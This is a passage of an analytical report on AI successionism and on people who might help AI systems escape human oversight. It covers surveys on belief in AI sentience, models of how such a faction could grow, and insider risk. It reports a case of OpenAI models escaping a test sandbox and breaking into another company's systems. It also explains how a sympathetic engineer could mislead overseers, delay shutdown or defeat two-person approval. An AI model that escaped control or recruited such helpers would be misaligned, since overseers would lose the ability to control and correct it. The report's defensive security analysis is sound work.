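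The claim that such people hold key positions therefore depends on witnesses who do not name them, including Jaron Lanier and Sun. Sun has heard such views from prominent people. At a conference, one of them said he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. Another told her he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to people next year. Sun calls these views "successionist-lite" and doubts that they are common at AI companies.

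Lanier, Sun and Vox's reporter give similar accounts of a small but well-connected minority. Their agreement makes the accounts more credible, but the three move in overlapping circles and may have met some of the same people.

### Musk and the "biological bootloader"

In a post on 4 October 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, called spreading superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader". The post had more than five million views when Torres reproduced it ten days later.

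Musk had used the phrase before. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 post in which he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called it unfortunate that this was becoming more probable. In April 2025 he repeated that this seemed increasingly likely but didn't call it unfortunate, and by October 2026 he was describing a way for the bootloader to succeed.

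People disagree about what Musk meant by the post. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people are building a successor species. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, argues that Musk has no loyalty to humanity as a species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) more mildly suggests that he had recast an old warning and still worried about safety.

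Comparing people to a bootloader leaves open whether they would survive. Arena Magazine, writing before the latest post, explains that a computer doesn't need to delete its bootloader, which stops doing anything once the main program is running. On that reading, people might survive but would no longer decide anything important.

Musk's other statements in 2026 suggest roughly this. He told Dwarkesh Patel that humans would be unable to control something vastly more intelligent, but that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". He told his biographer Walter Isaacson much the same on 20 October, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. He expected superintelligent AI to treat people somewhat like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He still thought it might threaten human survival, and said he had joined the race because he could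 not stop it.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz would not quite call Musk a successionist, because Musk would prefer humans to survive, but he thinks Musk would not be very upset if they didn't. That seems fair, though Mowshowitz also warns that Musk often says things that are untrue. Musk is helping to build the systems that he expects to take control from people. He has not asked anyone to defy oversight, but an employee who wanted to loosen the limits on a model could easily take his remarks as encouragement. A colleague who wanted to keep those limits could point to his worries about safety.

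On 19 October Musk also wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" some people, and that he might be one of them. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that he did not define the term. In internet slang, it usually means winning someone over completely in a single encounter, so Musk, who heads an AI company, may have been admitting that an AI could do this to him.

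### No survey of laboratory staff

No published survey appears to measure how common successionism is among AI company staff. People sometimes cite a figure of 5% to 10% in online arguments, but it doesn't come from such a survey.

A useful survey would have to promise anonymity to a random sample of staff and ask them separately whether AI could one day be a worthy successor to humanity, whether human extinction would be acceptable, and whether today's systems should have fewer restrictions. Someone who holds one of these views might reject the other two. The research on radicalisation suggests that even people who hold all three might never act on them.

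Broad labels make the guesswork worse. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the term "TESCREAL" for a loose group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres thinks the people who hold these beliefs are a tiny part of humanity with enormous power over its future. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything about the people building AI. Many effective altruists work to keep AI under human control, so a count of oversight's opponents based on the label would include some of its strongest supporters.

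### Why builders might want to believe it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit theorizes that such views appeal to people who build AI because these people feel cognitive dissonance. A developer may know the arguments that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, yet spend her days making AI more capable and want to think of herself as a good person.

Ruth could resign, but she has easier ways to feel better. She might decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for her company to build the technology than for a worse one to do it. Or she might decide that AI ought to replace us. That would relieve her more than the other two, because the outcome she dreaded would become her goal, and she could see herself as a hero for building AI instead of a danger to the world.

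Kulveit describes other sources of discomfort, all of which successionism eases. It is sad to think that machines will surpass everything people are proud of, and frightening to think about extinction. People want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the next technology may end it.

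Successionism can spread without anyone designing it to comfort people. People combine familiar ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism and faith in progress, and pass on the combinations that make them feel better. Kulveit expects the pressure toward such views to grow as superhuman AI approaches, and to be strongest among people socially closest to those building it, but thinks successionism is a less common response than the milder excuses.

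Sun's interviews are consistent with Kulveit's theory but do not test it, because almost any mixture of answers would have fitted it. When Sun asked researchers why they were building something they thought so dangerous, most said that the benefits would be worth it or that someone else would build it anyway. Some also wanted a share of the money, and few gave a successionist answer.

A simpler explanation is that people who like the idea of superior machine minds may be more likely to go into AI. Hans Moravec was writing about machines as humanity's children in the 1980s, and Page argued with Musk in 2015, when AI was too weak for many people to feel guilty about building it. Someone could test the two explanations by asking staff about their views when they join a company and again some years later. If Kulveit is right, successionism should grow most among those who arrived worried and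 went on making AI more capable. The work probably did not cause successionism if it is as common among new staff as among long-serving staff.

### Objections to Kulveit's theory

One reader of Kulveit's essay objects to explaining why opponents believe something before answering their arguments. The reader would have preferred three separate essays: a neutral account of how ideas spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of its appeal. Kulveit calls such ideologies "both false and dangerous", but most of the essay sets aside whether successionism is true, and the counter-arguments are in an appendix.

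The same reader says that one could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Someone who quits a well-paid job to warn people about extinction also has a reason to keep believing in the danger, because otherwise the sacrifice was pointless. The belief makes them a hero too, and their friends probably share it. The reader suggests that the essay is itself a new weapon in the contest between the two movements.

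Kulveit partly accepts this criticism, but replies that readers find the abstract theory confusing without an example. Kulveit adds that several examples would have been better than one, and that the spread of beliefs about AI doom deserves similar treatment. Another reader defends the essay, arguing that people in the industry who want to replace the human race are dangerous, so it helps to know how someone comes to want that.

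The objections are sound, but they show only that the theory cannot settle who is right about AI, not that it is wrong. If Ruth's belief comforts her, she has a reason to check it again, though she might still find that it was true. Kulveit recommends being suspicious of any surprisingly neat answer that makes you the hero, and this is also good advice for the man who left his job.

### What Aum Shinrikyo did with its scientists

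Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, shows what can happen when a group that expects the end of the world recruits a few scientists. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded it in the 1980s. He attracted followers through yoga classes, books and lectures, and promised them enlightenment and supernatural powers. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more than a thousand of whom had given up their homes and jobs to live in its communes.

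Some of Aum's members were highly trained. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company before he took charge of Aum's science. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist from the University of Tsukuba, worked out how to make the nerve gas sarin. Aum released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. Three of the five men who released the gas on the subway had studied physics, and a fourth was a heart surgeon.

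A scientific education did not protect these people from Asahara's teachings. Their skills also mattered far more than their numbers, since thousands of ordinary members knew nothing about the weapons and could not have made them.

But having a few scientists was not enough without the right expertise and equipment. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, led Aum's attempts to make biological weapons. The group tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax but killed no one, and its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, concluded that the biological programme failed while the chemical one was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

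Believers who work at AI companies would have an advantage over Aum. Aum had to build its own laboratories and learn unfamiliar work, whereas Ruth's employer already gives her equipment, money and a powerful AI system.

Aum's scientists and Faggella's guests were in very different social conditions. The scientists left their professions, lived under a leader they believed was enlightened, and had little contact with anyone who might argue with them. Aum murdered a member who wanted to leave. Faggella's guests went home after the gathering, and most returned to colleagues who disagreed with them. Asahara also ordered his followers to kill, while Sutton, for example, wants any transfer of power to be voluntary.

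Aum is also a poor example of how views spread through an elite. Its scientists were mostly young and obscure, and they joined for religious reasons, not through influential friends. Aum is famous because of its attacks, while the many religious movements whose scientists harmed no one are mostly forgotten. It shows how much damage a few experts can do once they belong to a violent group, but it is no evidence that people who accept the idea of an AI successor are likely to form such a group.

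## How large a faction could become and what predicts its growth

Many people treat AI as a friend, and some think it can feel, but few seem to want it free of human oversight. In American surveys, large majorities want people to stay in charge of AI, including most of those who think a sentient machine would deserve respect. A pro-autonomy faction could therefore stay very small for years. It could also grow quickly if members recruited friends faster than other members left. Nobody has measured either rate, so growth models can show what a faction would need to become large, but not how likely that is.

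### Young people with AI companions

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found in a study across 11 countries that more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

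Someone who confides in a chatbot has more reason to defend it than someone who uses it for homework, so these figures suggest that many people could become emotionally attached to an AI system. Most of these attachments do not seem very strong. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend called the relationship high quality, compared with only 12% of Poles.

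About 93% of Gallup's sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most knew someone who could dispute a chatbot's claims. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup could not tell whether they turned to AI because they were lonely, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

### Belief that AI can feel

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run AIMS, a public survey about sentient AI, since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the latest wave, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults in late 2024. When asked whether sentient robots or AIs exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. If the sample is accurate, about 45 million American adults believed that some machines could already feel.

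The belief did not seem to be spreading at the time. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 18.8% held it in 2023, and the difference between the two survey waves is small enough to be chance. Both came before the spiral personas and the GPT-4o protests of 2025, which may have changed some minds.

AI researchers are more doubtful than the public that today's systems have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and 825 American adults, in May 2024. It asked how likely it was that AI had subjective experience, defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. Both groups thought it much more likely by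 2100, with medians of 70% among researchers and 60% among the public. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, and the sample was not designed to represent staff at the leading AI companies.

### Respect without freedom

Not everyone who believes in AI sentience should be counted as a possible opponent of oversight. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of Americans thought sentient AIs deserved respect and 85% thought AIs should remain subservient to humans, as cited in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). At least 56% must therefore have held both views (71 + 85 − 100 = 56).

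That figure is approximate because the AIMS agreement percentages exclude people with no opinion. But *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the same pattern in the first wave, a survey of 1,232 adults. About 75% said sentient AIs deserved respect, only 48% said they belonged in the "moral circle", and most said AIs should be subservient to humans. People who were more cautious about developing sentient AI were neither more nor less concerned for its interests.

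Eriksson and colleagues then asked 589 American adults how acceptable they found various actions, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

| Action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| An organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
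| An institution respecting an AI's requests about its working conditions | 4.17 |
| Treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard | 3.65 |
| Forcing a personal AI to do tasks it was programmed to refuse | 2.64 |

On average, people thought it right to be polite to an AI and also acceptable to switch it off against its stated wishes. But only about 70 people rated each action, and an average can hide a minority who object strongly. Deleting the companion scored less than a point above neutral, so a fair number of people probably did object to it. These objectors resemble the pool of possible sympathisers more closely than the 17% do.

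The public may also be somewhat less comfortable with these shutdowns than the table suggests, because Eriksson and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When the AIMS researchers also gave their 2024 survey to 1,510 Prolific users, these users showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it than the nationally representative sample did. A ban on developing sentient AI had the support of 57% of the Prolific users, compared with 66% of the national sample.

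Belief in sentience is also a poor measure because, as that ban suggests, people may fear a machine more if they think it has a mind. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. When asked what such a system should be entitled to, both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and a right to computing resources.

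People who care about the welfare of AIs can also worry about the dangers they pose. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, and 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Safety researchers agreed most strongly. They were also the most worried about catastrophic risks and the least inclined to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and about 90% of the people Field contacted did not reply, so it cannot show how common it is to hold both concerns.

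### Fear of losing control

Surveys that ask about control directly find widespread worry. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025. Another 25% were not at all concerned, but many of them may have thought it would never happen, and probably few wanted it.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, a survey of 2,000 American adults by the consultancy Bryson Gillette (2025), described superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at almost every mental task. It found that 64% opposed developing such AI, either altogether or until people had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal course of business or as quickly as possible. Most of this 16% would not count as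 siding with AI, because someone can want companies to build superhuman AI quickly and still expect them to control it.

People who work in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. But heavily regulated development had the most support among them, so some must have supported both. The sample of 2,000 probably included few such workers, and the result does not show what they think about AI escaping its owners.

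Public opinion about AI can be slow to change. The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 results from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found significant changes in only nine. One was that people felt more threatened by AI, which would make it harder for a faction to grow.

### From sympathy to action

In the 2023 wave of the AIMS survey, 37.7% of people supported legal rights for sentient AIs, and 35.6% said they "would consider joining" a demonstration on their behalf. Considering a demonstration takes little commitment, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey answers may not show how likely people are to act, or how much an issue matters to them compared with everything else in their lives.

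Many more people may sympathise with a cause than act for it. In 1983 Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed people in a community near Amsterdam about a huge demonstration against nuclear missiles. Roughly three quarters sympathised with it, but only about one in twenty went, which is about one in fifteen of the sympathisers. Some sympathisers were never asked to go, many who were asked did not intend to, and others meant to go but stayed at home.

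If one in fifteen of the Americans who would consider demonstrating for sentient AIs did so, about 2% of adults, or several million people, would turn out. That estimate is probably far too high. The Dutch peace movement was well organised and its supporters had no doubt that the missiles existed, whereas most Americans do not believe that sentient AI exists yet. People could also march for kinder treatment of AI without objecting to humans being able to shut it down. Far fewer people would be willing to break their employer's rules in secret than to march.

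How many sympathisers would join a faction depends on how people influence one another, which sociologists have modelled in several ways.

### Steady growth over a long time

The sociologist Rodney Stark, who had studied the first American Moonies with Lofland, asked in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) how a tiny sect could have taken over the Roman Empire. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% every decade, or about 3.4% a year. At that rate, there would have been only 7,500 in the year 100 and about 218,000 in 200, but 6.3 million in 300 and almost 34 million in 350, more than half the empire's population.

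Stark concluded that Christianity did not need mass conversions to succeed if it grew by 40% a decade. That rate was realistic, since the Mormons had grown by about 43% a decade over the previous century. However, he chose it because it connected a guess about the number of Christians at the beginning with estimates of the number at the end, so his calculation shows that steady growth could have been enough, not that it happened. Christianity is also one of the most successful movements in history, and most new religions stay small or die out.

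A faction of 4,000 people that grew as fast as Stark estimates the early church did would have 5,600 members after ten years and about 21,500 after fifty. To reach a million in ten years, it would have to grow by 74% every year. To matter within the next decade or so, a faction would therefore have to grow much faster than the early church or be able to have an effect with few members.

### A crowd of 100

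In 1978, Mark Granovetter described how a crowd can suddenly change its behaviour. He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for a third, and so on up to 99.

1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement.
2. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in.
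3. The person with threshold 2 sees two rioters and joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody else would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a survey could not distinguish this crowd from the one that riots.

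The same could happen if a company told 100 engineers to delete a model that many of them liked. One open refusal might lead to dozens more or to none, depending on whether a second person was ready to follow the first. This is another reason to be cautious about predicting a faction's size from opinion polls.

The model applies best to acts that others can see. An engineer who secretly leaves a limit off cannot encourage his colleagues, because they don't know about it. In a real company, people also see only what those around them do, and they may change their minds about how much support they need. A private dinner like Victor's could lower people's thresholds by showing them how many others agree.

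### A tipping point near 25%

Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to change what a group does. In experiments published in 2018, they put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned a little money if the names matched, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep using a different name whatever happened.

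When these people made up less than about 25% of a group, the group kept the old name. At about 25% or more, they could win over the rest. In one case, one extra person was enough to change the outcome.

The experiments don't show that a quarter of the public could free AI from oversight. Participants had no attachment to the old name, and they earned more by switching once enough others had. An engineer who joins colleagues in ignoring a safeguard, however, could lose his job and harm patients. The tipping point would probably be higher for a change that people think is wrong or dangerous, though the experiments didn't test this.

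The 25% also refers to people who deal with each other directly, so two people would be enough in a team of eight. They might change a minor habit, such as whether the team writes a report each time the hospital's agent does something odd, even if public opinion stayed the same.

### A worked example

Steady growth, thresholds and tipping points all describe how people influence each other. Chatbots could also recruit people directly, as the spiral personas seem to have done. The following illustration includes recruitment by both people and chatbots, and all its numbers are assumptions.

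Yearly change in members = aU + (b − d)N

- U is the number of people who use chatbots, here 1.2 billion.
- a is the share of users who join each year without a member recruiting them, here one in a million.
- N is the number of members at the start of the year.
- b is the number of recruits each member brings in per year, here 0.1, or one recruit for every ten members.
- d is the share of members who leave each year, here 0.4.

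The figure for d is close to the rate at which Moonies who joined after the workshops Barker studied left the movement, about 37% a year.

In the first year, 1,200 people join through chatbots. In the second year, another 1,200 join through chatbots, members recruit 120 and 480 people leave, which brings the group to 2,040. It reaches about 3,300 after five years and levels off at 4,000, where 1,200 people join through chatbots, 400 join through members and 1,600 leave each year.

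The members could not sustain the group by themselves, because they recruit replacements for only a quarter of those who leave. If chatbots stopped producing recruits, the group would shrink by 30% a year and have fewer than 100 members after 11 years. The next table shows results for other values of a and d, with everything else the same.

| Recruits per million users (a) | Share who leave each year (d) | What happens to a group of 4,000 |
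|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Stays at 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.4 | Grows to 40,000 and stops |
| 0 | 0.4 | Shrinks by 30% a year |
| 1 | 0.2 | Grows to 12,000 and stops |
| 1 | 0.1 | Gains 1,200 members every year |
| 1 | 0.05 | Reaches about 22,000 in ten years and 50,000 in twenty, growing faster each year |

Doubling the number of people recruited by chatbots would double the group's final size, but halving the share of members who leave would triple it. The biggest change comes when members recruit more people than the group loses. From then on, the group no longer needs chatbots to grow and can spread through its members alone, as early Christianity did in Stark's account.

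A company can change *a* very quickly by altering or retiring a model. That may be roughly what happened to the spiral personas, whose numbers fell after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. A company has much less control over *b* and *d*, which depend on friendships among members.

The formula treats all members alike, sets no limit on the number of potential recruits and leaves out sudden events. It also doesn't account for who the members are. Suppose 10,000 people in the world have authorised access to the most powerful AI systems. If they were as likely to join as any other chatbot user, a faction of 4,000 would include 0.03 of them on average. They would have to be about thirty times as likely to join for the average to reach one. People who build AI may well differ from other users by that much, so a small faction that appealed to them could matter more than a large one that did not.

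### What predicts growth, from strongest to weakest evidence

1. **Ties to members.** Friends and relatives brought in most of the recruits in several very different movements. Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer is especially helpful because it compared people who had all applied to join the campaign and been accepted. Those who went to Mississippi had more and stronger ties to other participants than those who withdrew. A shared belief in the cause could not explain the difference.
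2. **Organisers.** Somebody has to call the meeting and ask people to come. McAdam's participants also belonged to more organisations than those who withdrew, and part of the Dutch peace movement's difficulty was that no one had asked some of its sympathisers. The evidence is a little weaker than for ties because organisers may choose causes that are already growing.
3. **Retention.** A group that loses 40% of its members every year must work hard just to stay the same size. The arithmetic is certain, but there is little evidence about how long people stay in groups that support AI autonomy, or why they leave.
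4. **A triggering event.** The withdrawal of GPT-4o brought thousands of people into a protest within hours. This shows that an event can gather people who already care, but it is one case, and companies have retired many other models with much less trouble. Nobody can say in advance which event will work.
5. **A visible grievance.** An AI that seemed to suffer, or a company that seemed cruel to it, would give people something to be angry about. Grievances are much more common than movements, so they cannot predict much by themselves. Anger may enlarge the pool of sympathisers, as Sageman thought it did for the jihad, without bringing many of them in.
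6. **A tolerable cost.** More people will sign a petition than risk prison, so a low cost should produce more members. But strict groups may be more committed because membership costs something. The evidence points both ways, and cost may predict what members are willing to do better than it predicts how many there are.

The predictors are ordered by how good the evidence for them is, so one near the bottom could still have a large effect. Their effects also depend on each other. For example, a model's retirement might anger a million people, but if they don't know each other and nobody organises them, most will probably stop complaining after a week.

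### How to tell whether a faction is growing

An ordinary opinion poll could not find a faction of 4,000. A random sample of 2,000 chatbot users would contain 0.007 members on average, so nearly everyone who claimed to belong would be joking or would have misunderstood the question. Other measurements would be more useful:

- the share of the public who object to shutting down an AI that asks to continue, with the same wording and the same kind of sample each time
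- the number of people who are active from month to month, instead of the number of posts, since a few enthusiasts can write thousands
- whether new members came through a friend, a chatbot or a public event
- the share of members who are still active a year later
- the number of full-time organisers, regular meetings and paying supporters
- open refusals by staff at AI companies, counted separately from confirmed cases of secret help

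Differences between samples can look like changes of opinion. If a pollster had used a Prolific sample one year and a nationally representative one the next, support for banning sentient AI would have seemed to rise nine points even if nobody had changed their mind.

Most of what the list covers is lawful, and researchers could study much of it through public posts and anonymous surveys, without tracking individual members. The third and fourth measurements are the most informative because they would replace the guesses in the formula. Suppose 1,000 members recruit 150 people in a year, and 300 of the members leave. The group then still depends on newcomers from elsewhere. If the next 1,000 members recruit 250 people and only 200 leave, the group could keep growing even after a company retired the chatbot that had produced its first members.

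## What human helpers change about containing an AI

A person who sides with an AI system can give it things it may lack, such as a password or a colleague's trust. As of December 2026, no public case appears to show an insider doing this out of conviction or attachment, though at least one outsider has tried. Organisations can reduce the risk with the methods they already use against spies and thieves, but nobody knows how well these methods work. They can also make a workplace slower and less trusting.

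### What a person can supply

Suppose the hospital's engineer wants to help the scheduling agent go free. He has five things to offer.

1. Authorised access: the hospital already lets him change the agent's settings, so nobody is surprised when he logs in.
2. Physical presence: he can walk into the room where the computers are. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I’m Sorry Dave*, a comparison of human and AI insiders, say that AI systems have much less scope than people to act on physical objects, though robots and drones are narrowing the gap.
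3. Legal standing: he can sign a contract, rent a building or hire a lawyer. The agent can do none of these in its own name.
4. Credibility: if he tells the duty manager that the agent is working normally, she will probably believe him because she has known him for years.
5. Delay: he can persuade her to wait another day before she switches the agent off.

Even a delay can matter, because a lot can happen while people hesitate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of an isolated test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. One OpenAI team had noticed some unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how much was going on. There is no sign that anyone held the news back on purpose, but someone who wanted the models to go free could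 have caused a similar delay by saying nothing.

### Why approval depends on loyalty

Chin and colleagues argue that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. At the hospital, the engineer reads the agent's log, the manager decides what to do, and the engineer carries out her decision. If he is disloyal, he can mislead her about the log and then disobey her, and she may still think the loop is working.

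For this reason, Chin and colleagues add that the goals of the people inside a system must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Skill cannot make up for misaligned goals. An inspector who notices 95 of every 100 faults but reports none is no more useful than having no inspector, and may do more harm because the manager thinks someone is checking.

A rule that two people must approve any change to the agent's permissions also gives no protection if both of them want the agent to be free. Technical locks depend less on anyone's judgement, since an engineer cannot give the agent a permission that he doesn't have. But somebody has to install the locks, maintain them and decide when to open them.

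Loyalty here means commitment to the purpose of oversight rather than obedience to a boss. A loyal engineer would refuse the manager's order to hide a dangerous fault from the hospital's board.

### The search for documented cases

The closest case is James, a man in upstate New York who goes by his middle name. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he came to believe in 2025 that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. He hid the plan from the company because he feared it would shut the chatbot down, and he called the plan "a top secret mission between me and the bot". CNN reports that he planned to move ChatGPT to a system in his basement, and that ChatGPT advised him on how and where to buy the system.

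James knowingly tried to help an AI system escape its overseers, and his motives seem to have included conviction and attachment. But he had no special access to the model, and neither report suggests that he obtained its weights, which he would have needed to move it. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone. He stopped after reading a newspaper article about a man with a similar experience, and now says he was in an AI-induced delusion.

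*Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) describes a second, less certain case, a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. The lawsuit alleges that Gavalas fell in love with Google's chatbot Gemini and believed he had been chosen to free it from "digital captivity". According to the lawsuit, as reported by Fortune (2026), he went to an area near Miami's airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, which never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Although there was nothing at the airport for him to free, Gavalas was willing to take great risks for an AI system if the allegations are true.

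Some users have helped in smaller ways. One person in Moore and colleagues' study kept pasting a chatbot's saved personality into new conversations, which helped the character get round a restriction. But this happened inside the company's own service, and the company could still switch the model off.

The closest case involving an insider is Blake Lemoine's, but he publicly argued for LaMDA and did not try to get it out of Google.

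Outsiders have made documented attempts, but no insider is known to have secretly helped an AI system for the AI's sake. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations tend to underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide what they do. A company that caught one might also prefer to keep quiet. But many people who act from conviction want others to know, as Lemoine did, so a large number of hidden cases seems unlikely.

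### Theft for money or a rival

Insiders have taken AI secrets for other reasons. A jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that the American government has sanctioned his business network and that he is appealing. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* covers a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's AI company accused a former researcher of taking confidential information to a competitor.

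Neither man is said to have wanted an AI system to be free. A thief who sells a model expects the buyer to control it, so these cases are not examples of siding with AI. They do show that trusted staff at leading companies can have the chance to take valuable things, and someone with a different motive might have the same chance.

### The odds among 200 people

Suppose 200 people have access to a powerful AI system, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to help it escape. The chance that all 200 are unwilling is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one willing helper is about 87%.

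| People with access | Chance that each would help | Chance of at least one helper |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% |

Cutting the number of people with access by 90% has almost exactly the same effect as making everyone ten times as trustworthy, and is probably much easier.

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the security researcher Sella Nevo makes a similar calculation about theft. If a company's head trusted each of 50 employees with 98% confidence, and all 50 could copy the model weights, the chance of a leak would still be almost two-thirds. Nevo doubts that any head of a leading AI company has 50 employees they can trust that much. The 2% risk per employee covers bribery and extortion as well as belief, so the share who would help an AI out of sympathy should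 be smaller.

If two people must approve any loosening of the system's limits, and the company pairs them at random, both are sympathisers in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of pairings, or one in 10,000. But sympathisers may work in the same team, or have recommended each other for jobs. If a sympathiser's partner is also a sympathiser 10% of the time, the figure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. A company that made 1,000 such decisions a year could expect one pair of sympathisers every ten years in the first case and one every year in the second.

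The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The 1% is invented, because there seems to be no survey of AI company staff to base it on.
- The 87% assumes that one person's willingness tells us nothing about another's. If sympathisers cluster, the same average is compatible with many companies that have none and a few that have several.
- Everyone with access can do equal damage. In practice, some of the 200 could do very little.
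- Someone who is willing gets a chance to act, and nobody notices in time. The 87% is the chance that a helper exists, which is much higher than the chance that an AI system escapes.
- Honest partners read what they sign. If they approve everything without looking, one sympathiser is enough.

The last assumption may be the weakest, because people who approve dozens of harmless requests a week tend to stop reading them.

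### What vetting can find

Personnel security is the practice of reducing the harm that trusted people can do to an organisation. Martin and Mercer divide it into checks before someone gets access, measures while they have it, and foundations such as good leadership and a culture in which people take security seriously.

The first check is vetting, in which an employer confirms a candidate's identity and work history, looks for a criminal record, and sometimes tests for psychological weaknesses. Vetting can catch people who lie about their past, and some insiders are hostile before they are hired. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby while he was a student at Cambridge, and he later held a senior post in British intelligence. But Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders turned after they were hired. A woman who has no opinion about AI on her first day might grow fond of a model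 after testing it for a year, and an interview before she was hired could not have detected that attachment.

Martin and Mercer give no error rate for vetting. They say specialists are still struggling to find valid and reliable warning signs, and that the evidence about why insiders turn against their organizations is flimsy. Narcissism and a few other traits are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

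Even a much better test would make many mistakes, because helpers are presumably rare. Imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom would help an AI escape. A test that caught eight of the ten and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would reject about 58 people, about 50 of whom would not have helped an AI escape. The other two helpers would get jobs, and passing the test would probably make people trust them more.

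Asking applicants what they think about AI would be an even worse test. Most people with radical opinions never act on them, and anyone planning to help an AI system secretly could lie. Going by Field's small survey, an employer that rejected everyone who cared about AI welfare would also lose many safety researchers.

### Separated duties and random pairing

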